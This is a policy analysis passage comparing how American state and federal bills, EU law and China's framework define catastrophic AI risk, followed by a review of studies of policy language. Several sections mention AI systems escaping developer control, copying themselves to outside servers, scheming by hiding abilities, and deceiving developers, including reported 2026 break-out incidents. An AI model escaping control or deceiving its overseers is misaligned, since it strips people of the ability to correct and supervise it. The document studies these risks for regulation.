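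Fifty people is a very low threshold by the standards of the older literature, where one proposed definition of a global catastrophe starts at 10 million deaths. Human extinction would meet California's definition if a model caused it in one of the listed ways. Ord's "unrecoverable dystopia" might not, since people could live under it for centuries without injury or property damage. The definition also sets a number for the size of the harm but not for how likely it must be to count as a "material" risk, so two companies could disagree about whether they had to address a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster.

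The duties are much lighter than those in SB 1047. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information about each new model and report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and tell the state about risks from models they use internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for these larger developers. The law does not require a shutdown switch or forbid the release of a dangerous model.

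SB 53 does little about two of the objections in Newsom's veto message. It still selects models by compute, regardless of how people use them, and adds a revenue test that narrows the main duties further. Legislators admitted in the text that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks that need another law. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener had a better answer to Newsom's demand for evidence. It quoted the working group's finding that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown in the few months since its draft report. But the lighter duties probably did more than the new evidence to make the bill acceptable. The committee's September analysis lists changes made "to address opposition concerns", including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million and the removal of outside audits that would have started in 2030.

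### Why "catastrophic", and why a single incident

The drafters do not seem to have explained why they replaced "critical" with "catastrophic". One likely reason is that Newsom had used the phrase "catastrophic harm" twice in his veto message. Another is that AI companies used the word in their own safety policies, and SB 53 made it a legal duty to publish and follow such policies.

"Existential" would have been a poor legal trigger, because an attorney general could not enforce fines after human extinction and a court could not easily decide whether humanity had permanently lost its potential. The law instead applies to harms with more than 50 victims, though extinction risk was part of the argument for the bill. The committee's September analysis quotes the extinction statement of May 2023 and names loss of control as one of the concerns behind it.

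Weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control are listed because of what the working group called "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older technology. A search engine might lead someone to an article about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could combine many such articles into instructions for making a new pathogen. The committee reasoned that each of the listed dangers had once required expert knowledge. The same reasoning explains the exclusion for publicly available information.

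SB 53's definition of harm was limited to a "single incident" late in the drafting. In July 2025, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill covered harm to more than 100 people from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By September, amendments had widened the definition by lowering the threshold to 50 people and narrowed it by removing "scheme, or course of conduct". Legislators probably removed the phrase because a single incident, with a date, a place and a list of victims, is easier to prove. SB 53 requires a company's report to give the date of the incident and explain why it qualifies, which a company could not do for a gradual harm such as a loss of trust in elections.

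Another late change, to the wording on cyberattacks, has had less attention. The July text counted a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final law counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a gang supervised every step as a model shut down a city's hospitals, the risk would appear to fall outside the definition, even if more than 50 patients died. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave the gang precise instructions.

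The rules for reporting incidents are narrower still. A company must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model copied itself to an outside server and ran there for a week without hurting anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, OpenAI and Anthropic would not have had to report the break-ins by AI agents that they disclosed in 2026 as losses of control, unless someone was hurt.

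Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that enforcement would have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This criticism is fair because, under SB 53, companies write the main documents about themselves. The law protects safety employees who report a catastrophic danger, but legislators removed the same protection for contractors.

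### New York and Illinois adopt California's definition

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The amendment replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains, and adopted California's definition of the term almost word for word.

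The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps some firmer rules than California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. It also sets up an office within the Department of Financial Services and charges large developers for its costs. Before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, these developers must file a statement of who owns them and whom to contact, and they must renew it every two years. This resembles registration more than a licence, because the office does not judge whether the model is safe. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and enforcement begins on 1 January 2027.

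In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) dates the signing to 6 July, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) dates it to 7 July. The sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said the law put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies a common model for state regulation emerging from the three laws. Every developer above the compute threshold is likely to operate in at least one of these states, so California's definition already works rather like a national one.

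The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state senate passed, also includes the outside audit that California had dropped. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions for trade secrets and security. But the audits check whether companies comply with "their own standards", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) puts it, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

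### China's framework and the word *anquan*

China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published the *AI Safety Governance Framework* 2.0 in September 2025 as guidance for companies and officials. It carries no penalties. The framework suggests grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it operates. It sets no threshold for deaths or compute.

The framework goes further on loss of control than the American and European laws. It allows for the possibility that AI will make a sudden leap in ability, acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. This is close to the scenario that most worried the researchers of 2023. The framework also uses "loss of control" to mean a state losing control over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which can happen even if the AI itself remains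 under human control.

The framework's Chinese title contains the word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". The official English title uses "safety", but the committee that published the framework has "cybersecurity" in its English name, where "security" translates the same word. A passage about *anquan* may therefore concern an accident, an attack or a threat to the state, and readers can tell which only from the context. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a literal Chinese translation of the name would hardly have changed. Counts of "safety" in English versions of Chinese documents partly reflect the translators' choices.

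Because the framework sets no thresholds, Chinese officials can name dangers that nobody can yet measure and revise the list without passing a law. But a company can ignore the framework's warning about loss of control without breaking any rule, unless a binding rule elsewhere covers the same conduct.

| Text | Harm that counts | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Systemic risk": wide harm to health, safety, rights or society, with no number | General-purpose models above 10^25 operations, and others the Commission adds | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents |
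| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Critical harm": mass casualties or, in most cases, $500 million of damage | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million | Shutdown ability, outside audits, no release at unreasonable risk |
| California, SB 53 | "Catastrophic risk": over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident | Developers above 10^26 operations; main duties only with revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 15 days |
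| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Similar, with 72 hours to report and a filing on ownership |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Similar, with 72 hours to report and yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| China, Framework 2.0 | Many risks, up to AI competing with people for control; no number | No threshold | None that are binding |

### Harms that are slow or spread out

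The best argument for a narrow definition is that people can enforce it. A developer can test whether its model would help someone make a nerve agent, and a prosecutor can later compare the test results with what happened. If unemployment rises over ten years, nobody can say how much of the increase one company's model caused. Other laws already deal with discrimination, privacy and fraud, and a frontier AI law that tried to cover them too might have failed to pass.

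Much of the harm that people expect from AI is gradual. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 86 documents on large-scale risks from AI and sorted the risks into 13 categories, from loss of control to discrimination, damage to democracy and harm to animals. They concluded that systemic risks tend to be cumulative and rarely have a single source. Their review summarizes academic writing without judging how plausible any of the risks are. Kasirzadeh, who proposed the accumulative hypothesis, is a co-author, so the review isn't wholly independent support for that idea. Still, it shows that a "single incident" test excludes much of the harm discussed in the literature.

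The committee's own account of the evidence makes the exclusion more awkward. The committee counts deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and job losses among the harms that have already occurred, and calls loss of control and widespread social harm by malicious actors "less-established". Yet the law's special duties apply to loss of control and not to bias or job losses. Legislators can argue that a catastrophe is worth preparing for before it happens, but critics of the Bletchley summit had asked for almost the reverse, with priority given to current harms.

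In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Roel Dobbe (2025) of Delft University of Technology also objects to the focus on models, arguing from the engineering of other dangerous systems that safety is a property of the whole arrangement of software, operators and organisations. The same model may be harmless in a school and dangerous in a power station's control room, but a compute threshold treats both uses alike. This is a good argument for also regulating use, as the EU does. It is less persuasive against regulating models, because only the developer can test a model before thousands of other organisations use it.

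Enforceability doesn't fully explain why California's final law limits catastrophic harm to a "single incident". If a model running without supervision stole $10,000 from each of 200,000 people over a year, the losses would total $2 billion, twice the state's threshold, and investigators could trace every theft to the same model. Under the July 2025 text, they could have added the thefts together as one scheme. Under the final law, the developer could argue that there were 200,000 incidents, none of them catastrophic. The older wording would have covered this case without extending the law to unemployment or public distrust. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that a bipartisan draft in Congress has since copied most of the states' definition without the words "single incident".

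## How bills before Congress define large-scale harm

The bills and drafts of 2025 and 2026 show how far apart American politicians are on what counts as a disaster, because sponsors can write the definition they want before they have the votes to enact it. Two House members adopted California's threshold of 50 casualties. Two senators listed damage to labour markets alongside loss of control. Two progressives want to ban AI that could disempower humanity, whether or not it has hurt anyone. None of these texts had become law by early December 2026, and any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

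### Hawley and Blumenthal on superintelligence and loss of control

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill would require the Energy Department to run a seven-year testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and parameters. The fine for releasing a model without taking part would be at least $1 million a day.

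Hawley and Blumenthal define "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has three characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

1. It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It could potentially change its own functions in ways that might plausibly get round human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

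The second characteristic sets a lower standard than the usual meaning of superintelligence, since AI that only equalled people would meet it. The third makes danger part of the definition. A system far more intelligent than any person would not qualify if it could not alter itself, even though it might deceive the people running it.

The threshold for a "loss-of-control scenario" is much lower. Hawley and Blumenthal list seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which is enough, and only the last mentions harm to humanity. Some are what researchers usually mean by loss of control, such as subverting a shutdown mechanism or pursuing goals the designers did not intend. Others include very ordinary behaviour. An AI system qualifies if it operates "beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which on a literal reading would include a bank's customer-service chatbot answering a question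 unrelated to banking.

The bill uses this wide definition mostly to guide testing, though it would be unworkable as the trigger for a ban. The department would estimate how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Besides loss of control, that term covers weaponisation by an enemy, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", in which a system hides its abilities or aims from the people in charge of it. It also covers "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". This is the closest any of the bills comes to the slow harms in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, though the "and" could be read to require all three kinds of erosion at once. Developers must take part in the tests, but the bill does not forbid them to release a model that does badly.

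Hawley and Blumenthal also use the word "existential", which Biden's order and the summit declarations left out. Their bill would have the department help Congress judge whether AI systems might "pose existential threats to humanity" and, within 360 days, send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that assessed "existential risks to humanity". The senators define neither phrase. They can leave "existential" vague because it sets a research question whose answer doesn't affect any company's liability. The department would also have to suggest ways of preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization".

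The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* still listed that as the latest action in June 2026. The bill's approach has attracted at least one other senator, Republican Marsha Blackburn. Her Senate draft has a part on AI risk with the same section headings, including the developers' "obligation to participate" and the evaluation programme.

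### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) circulated a discussion draft as part of a broader package, the Great American AI Act. On 23 July they and four colleagues introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act), a separate bill on the most capable models. One of the four, Scott Peters, credited researchers and civil society groups with improving the first draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

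At least one revision narrowed the text. The Future of Privacy Forum described a bipartisan draft, apparently of this bill, that lacked California's "single incident" condition. The July bill includes it. The developer of a model that committed thousands of small thefts could therefore argue, as under SB 53, that each was a separate incident.

The definition of "catastrophic risk" in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is mostly the same as California's. Both require more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Both also list the same three causes: an AI model helping with a weapon, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

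The bill usefully adds "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons. It would therefore apply if a model helped a gang write new malicious software for an attack on hospitals, even if the gang supervised every step. SB 53 appears to leave out this case.

The bill also keeps California's exclusions for public information, lawful federal activity and falls in share prices. The public information exclusion applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, so a rival's chatbot does not count. Another exclusion covers harm from a combination of programs if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm.

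Obernolte and Trahan's bill differs most from SB 53 on loss of control. California requires developers to report a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. Their bill lists "loss of control" of a frontier model as a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report within 72 hours even if nobody is hurt. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week and that such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors". The bill does not define loss of control, which leaves companies to decide for themselves whether they have to report an awkward event. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition would bring in reports about trivial misbehaviour.

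The copy of the bill on Trahan's website gives the compute threshold as "10✖26" operations. The sponsors surely meant 10^26, the figure in SB 53. Read literally, the threshold is 260 operations, and anyone who had trained a foundation model would count as a frontier developer.

A more lasting problem is that officials could raise the threshold but not lower it. Anderljung and colleagues expected better algorithms to let smaller training runs produce models with dangerous abilities. If that happens, the bill would cover a shrinking share of the models that can cause the harm it describes.

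The definition would also help determine which state laws survive. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements that developers disclose catastrophic risks, submit to outside audits of them or report incidents. States would therefore lose most of their power to regulate the harms covered by the federal definition, though they could still regulate how people use AI and protect children from it. The official in charge would be an under secretary of commerce "for AI Security", a title that follows the recent official preference for "security" over "safety".

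The bill was still pending on 20 October. Semafor reported that only a different text, by senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, had a chance of passing before 2027. The senators had not published it, but Cruz said it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". If that is its whole scope, it would not count cyberattacks and loss of control as catastrophic, although they are two of the main dangers in every frontier AI law passed so far.

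### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act contains a test that the state laws lack. Developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire a government-licensed evaluator to judge whether they had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

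Suppose an evaluator measures everything in lives. A model has a one-in-10,000 chance of contributing to an outbreak that kills 5,000 people, so the expected loss is half a life. If the evaluator accepts that the model will save 1,000 lives by speeding up drug research, the model passes. Now suppose the same model also has a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. With 8 billion people alive, the expected loss from that risk is 8,000 lives, and the model fails. But if the drug research is expected to save 10,000 lives, the model passes again despite the risk of extinction.

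Bostrom or Ord would object that this sum leaves out everybody who might have lived later. The bill has no rule for whether an evaluator should include them, or for how to compare lives with money. Extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as a disaster with fifty deaths, yet both fall on the same side of the bill's threshold. That difference could affect a decision mainly through the benefit test, and the result would depend on assumptions that the sponsors left open.

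Weighing risks against benefits is a normal way to regulate dangerous things, and drug regulators approve medicines that kill some patients if they save many more. But patients stand to gain from the drug and can usually refuse it, while the victims of an engineered virus might never have used the model that helped to make it. The test also sets no upper limit on risk, unlike the companies' commitments in Seoul. Developers tend to be optimistic about their products, and one that expects enormous benefits could justify enormous risks.

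Failing the test would not in itself stop a release. The evaluator would recommend corrections, the developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond, and the evaluator would then give an opinion on the plan. This part of the bill sets fines for failures such as not hiring an evaluator, withholding access or misrepresenting facts in a report. Developers and evaluators would still have reasons to take the result seriously, because developers would have to publish a redacted copy of each assessment and an evaluator that wrongly passed a model could lose its licence.

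### How "imminent" a catastrophe must be

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would need to find an "imminent catastrophic risk" to suspend a model, which the bill defines as a risk that is "present or impending". The secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without notice if the danger was too urgent to give it. The secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days at a time, after a hearing if the developer asked for one. Courts could overturn the final order only on limited grounds, such as it being arbitrary or unlawful. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

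Anthropic's draft bill, which the company circulated in Congress and Politico published on 16 October 2026, describes the danger in nearly the same words. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, passed the same thresholds for casualties or damage, and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

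The draft's resemblance to state law was deliberate. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) had recommended defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, describing the draft as a translation of that framework into legislative language. He added that it did not include everything Anthropic wanted to see in law.

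Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act define the danger similarly but differ mainly in who has to prove it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official acts first and the company goes to court later, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal court to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, notes that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer, its users and the public.

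Hashim argues that Anthropic's draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Part of that criticism also applies to the FRONTIER Act, which would make the secretary's emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic's draft goes further by also preventing states and their courts from suspending a model on such grounds. Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with good provisions on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research.

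Requiring that a danger be imminent works better for some dangers than others. Police can sometimes show that a group is close to releasing a virus. But if a model is copying itself to outside computers, the catastrophe might become imminent and then impossible to stop within hours, which is too little time to persuade a judge. It is reasonable to argue for going to court first, since a government could use a vague fear of catastrophe to punish a company it disliked. That concern is about officials' motives, though, and a very fast court procedure might address it with fewer drawbacks.

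Anthropic's text has no bill number or sponsor. Cimino said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### Sanders and Casar's ban

In March 2026, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, proposed a moratorium on building new AI data centres in a draft bill (U.S. Senate, 2026). Its findings quote a call, backed by Hinton and fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". In September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, proposed such a prohibition. The Office of Sen. Sanders described the aim as a ban on "systems that humanity cannot fully control".

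*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It also qualifies if it can "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

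The first part is so close to the wording of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill that Sanders and Casar almost certainly borrowed it, but their changes make it much broader. Hawley and Blumenthal require human-level ability across "most" domains, together with autonomy and a possible capacity for self-modification. Sanders and Casar require that ability only across "a broad range" and drop the other two conditions. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that some models on sale in 2026 already matched people across a broad range of tasks. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but its wording could extend the ban to products that few people would call superintelligent.

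The second part comes closer to the original meaning of existential risk than anything in the state laws. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) paraphrased it as AI "capable of destroying humanity". Disempowerment is broader than destruction, because people could permanently lose control of their future and all still be alive, as in Ord's "unrecoverable dystopia". The sponsors' example fits less well, because overthrowing one government, even the American one, would not disempower the rest of humanity.

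It seems hard to test safely for an ability to disempower humanity. Perhaps for this reason, Sanders and Casar would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. These are easier to test for, but unless the full text sets a minimum level of deception, a chatbot that pretended to know the answer to a question might qualify.

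Because the ban depends on what a system can do, it needs no threshold for deaths or damage. The penalties are by far the harshest in any of these texts. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. A new cabinet-level department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and advanced AI development would pause until the department had written its rules. Yet Sanders told reporters he feared an event on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, which humanity would survive. The bill had no bill number when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September.

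### Four invented events

Four imaginary cases make the differences between these definitions easier to compare.

In the first scenario, a frontier model gives a small group a step it needs to make a virus and could not have found elsewhere. The group releases the virus at a railway station, and 60 people die. In the second, a faulty AI system wrongly ends welfare payments to 20,000 families. In the third, a frontier model copies itself to an outside server and runs there for a week without harming anyone. In the fourth, ministries, banks and courts hand more and more decisions to AI over fifteen years, until people can no longer take them back.

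The table shows which part of each text, if any, would apply.

| Event | FRONTIER Act | SB 53 | EU systemic risk | Order 14409 | Sanders-Casar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak kills 60 | Catastrophic risk: over 50 deaths and help with a weapon | The same | Biological attack | None | Precursor ban: help with a weapon |
| Faulty system cuts off 20,000 families | None | None | Normally none; "high-risk" rules on public benefits instead | None | None |
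| Model escapes and harms nobody | Loss of control: report within 72 hours | Report only if it deceived its developer in a way that showed much higher risk | Loss of control | Only if its cyber abilities pass the NSA's threshold | Precursor ban, if it deceived people or modified itself |
| Institutions slip out of human control | None | None | Possibly, as harm to society as a whole | None | None, unless one of the systems counts as superintelligence |

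The outbreak is the easiest case because legislators had something like it in mind, but it only just qualifies. If 45 people had died and nobody else had been seriously hurt, the outbreak itself would have fallen short of the American threshold, although the model would have been just as dangerous. The virus would not trigger Order 14409, because the order's test measures only cyber abilities.

The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 apply only to harm from listed causes, so they would not cover the benefits system even if 60 people, the same number as in the outbreak, died because they could no longer pay for medicine. The system did not help with a weapon, escape control or commit anything like a listed crime. Some other law might help the families, and the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate agencies that use such systems.

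The texts differ most in how they treat the escaped model. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, its abilities might be grounds for a ban. Obernolte and Trahan's bill would require a report within three days, and the escape could also help persuade the commerce secretary that a catastrophe was imminent. California officials might never learn of the escape. The NSA might already have classed the model as a covered frontier model because of its hacking skills, but the escape would not change that status, and the order does not require the developer to tell the government anything.

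The fourth case is the closest to what Ord and Kasirzadeh mean by an existential catastrophe, but the American texts in the table barely cover it. Nobody has to die, the harm has no specific date, and each system may do exactly what its users ask, so changing the number of deaths in the definition would make no difference. The EU's definition could cover this case because it includes harm to society as a whole, but regulators would have to trace part of the harm to the capabilities of particular models.

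Hawley and Blumenthal's wording could cover the second and fourth events, since a benefits system that deviated from its programming would count as a loss-of-control scenario and the slow handover might erode civil liberties, competition and labour markets. But their programme would test only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which probably excludes the benefits system. The department's main duty on the handover would be to send Congress an assessment with options for responding.

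## What studies of policy language found

Some researchers have studied policy texts in bulk. One method is to count words and record which other words appear nearby, which anyone with the same documents can repeat. The other is to read each text and judge how its writers use a word such as "safety". A reader can notice an evasion that a program would miss, but a different reader might not see it. Several studies combine the two methods.

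### How a semantic network is built

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) used a program to compare official texts from 2023 to 2025 by the EU, the United States and China. They concluded that the three governments do not mean the same thing by "safety".

The program first joins set phrases such as "high risk" into single units, called tokens. A window 15 tokens wide, roughly the span of a complex clause, then moves along the text, and the program records which terms appear in it together. Common words often meet by chance, so Guo and Zhang correct for this with a score called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

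NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 1 means the two terms only appear together, 0 means they appear together as often as chance predicts, and −1 means they never appear together.

In the EU texts, "safety" appears in 1,626 windows and "health" in 975. The published scores imply about 7,400 windows in total, so the two words would appear together in roughly 210 by chance. They appear together in 715, which gives a score of 0.517.

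| Corpus | Closest neighbour of "safety" | Score | Windows with the neighbour | Of these, windows that also contain "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Health | 0.517 | 975 | 715 |
| US | Robustness | 0.383 | 15 | 14 |
| China | Stability | 0.242 | 135 | 128 |

The Chinese term *anquan* can mean either safety or security. Guo and Zhang infer that the EU treats AI as a product that must not injure anyone, the United States treats it as a machine that must work reliably, and China treats it as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They call this "structural incommensurability", meaning that governments use the same word for different things and so would struggle to coordinate even if they wanted to.

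The scores are hard to compare across sets of texts because they depend on how common "safety" is in each. *Anquan* appears in more than a third of the Chinese windows, so few words can appear near it much more often than chance would predict. The Chinese term for "rights and interests" scores only 0.225, even though it always appears near *anquan*. China's link between safety and stability scores 0.242, about half the score of Europe's link between safety and health, but it is stronger by a simpler measure. *Anquan* appears in 95% of the Chinese windows with "stability", while "safety" appears in 73% of the European windows with "health".

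The program also draws a network linking terms that appear together more often than chance predicts. A term's "degree centrality" is the share of the other terms it is linked to. "Risk" leads the American network with links to 19 of the 49 other terms, "high risk" leads the European one with 18, and *anquan* leads the Chinese one with 14. Guo and Zhang call *anquan* a "super-node" that joins technical safety to national security. But "safety" also has 14 links in both the European and American networks, where it ranks lower because other terms have more.

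Another measure, eigenvector centrality, scores a term higher when it is linked to well-connected terms. Guo and Zhang use it to find where governments exercise control. In the EU it picks out conformity assessment, the checks a product must pass before sale. In the United States it picks out sectors such as education and employment, and in China the labelling of AI-generated content. The European and Chinese results match existing rules, which is some reason to trust the method when there is enough text to analyse.

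### What the American result rests on

The American corpus seems to have been far too small. When a 15-token window moves through a text, a word that occurs once appears in exactly 15 windows. "Reliability", the second-closest neighbour of "safety", appears in 15 windows, and so does "robustness", so each seems to occur only once in the whole corpus, possibly in the same list. One or two sentences are not enough to show that the US government thinks of safety as an engineering property. "Finance", which ranks among the most influential terms in the American network, occurs six times.

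Guo and Zhang also give no full list of these documents, and the only American policy text they name as part of the corpus is Biden's executive order of October 2023. That order mostly uses "AI", but in the corpus "automated system" occurs 209 times, "AI" 151 times and "safety" 26 times. These counts, along with frequent mentions of privacy, discrimination and surveillance, seem to fit the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights much better. The White House published the Blueprint, which is guidance on automated systems, in October 2022. If it dominates the corpus, the American results mostly describe a text written before the period under study and before governments took up the vocabulary of frontier AI.

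Guo and Zhang pool the years 2023 to 2025 into one average network. Even with a better corpus, that network could not show whether "safety" moved closer to "security" after Trump took office. They describe their data as a snapshot and suggest a longer study.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Studies that compare two periods can give better evidence of change, though most of them concern the media. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), two annotators coded 400 sentences about danger, half from before ChatGPT's release and half from after. One annotator judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from worries about more sophisticated fraud, and some from vague unease about AI in general.

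*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that Swedish articles about short-term risks increased most after ChatGPT's release, while those about long-term risks increased more modestly. Most of the articles made no central argument about risk. The extinction warnings of 2023 were therefore probably a fairly small part of what Swedish readers saw.

*Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) uses automated language analysis and close reading to study EU policy documents and media articles. It finds an emphasis on four subjects: cybersecurity, the unequal distribution of computing resources between regions, education about AI, and risks that occur at scale. The last resembles the AI Act's "systemic risk", and extinction is not among the four.

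Kajava and colleagues built their study around two events, the spread of ChatGPT and the introduction of the AI Act. These overlapped because legislators were still negotiating the Act when ChatGPT appeared. Timing alone therefore cannot show whether a change in EU documents during those months reflected ChatGPT, the ordinary progress of the bill, or both.

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, looked for change among the people who build and finance AI. The study covers 14 texts from 2017 to 2025 by seven executives and investors, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the investor Marc Andreessen. Pérez-Urbina coded individual sentences for excessive trust in technology, or for opposition to it, and converted the codes into a score:

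1. Count each code per 1,000 words, so that long and short texts are comparable.
2. Give the codes judged most central or forceful a weight of two and the rest a weight of one.
3. Subtract the total for opposition from the total for trust.

Andreessen's texts received scores that were strongly and one-sidedly in favour of technology, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy scored furthest in the other direction. Ten of the 14 texts promised an almost utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable source of progress. Pérez-Urbina found that trust in technology rose after ChatGPT's release and that positions across the texts moved further apart.

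The evidence of change is weaker than it appears from the scores. Only four of the texts date from before 2023, and they come from three authors. Altman, Amodei, Andreessen and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI have no earlier text in the study, so some of the apparent polarisation may come from adding people with strong views. The scoring also gives a text two points for excessive trust if it proposes a technical remedy for a risk, but only one point against if it admits the risk. An executive who feared losing control of AI and called for research to prevent it could therefore score as a believer in technology's supremacy.

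### When AI becomes a security issue

Political scientists use securitisation theory to explain how a subject becomes a matter of security. Someone with authority presents a problem as a threat to the survival of something valuable, an audience accepts this, and measures that would normally be unacceptable become legitimate. The threat need not be real, because the theory is about persuasion. It can be a threat to a state, a single person or all of humanity, so "existential" has a much wider meaning here than in Bostrom's work and could apply to Harris's pensioner.

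Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to 25 American "speech acts", a term that covers reports and articles as well as speeches. They labelled passages with 30 codes, counted the codes, and interpreted the results by distinguishing three ways to talk about a danger:

- **Threat:** an enemy endangers something we value, so secrecy and exceptional powers are justified.
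- **Risk:** some conditions could lead to harm, so officials should take precautions and build in safety margins.
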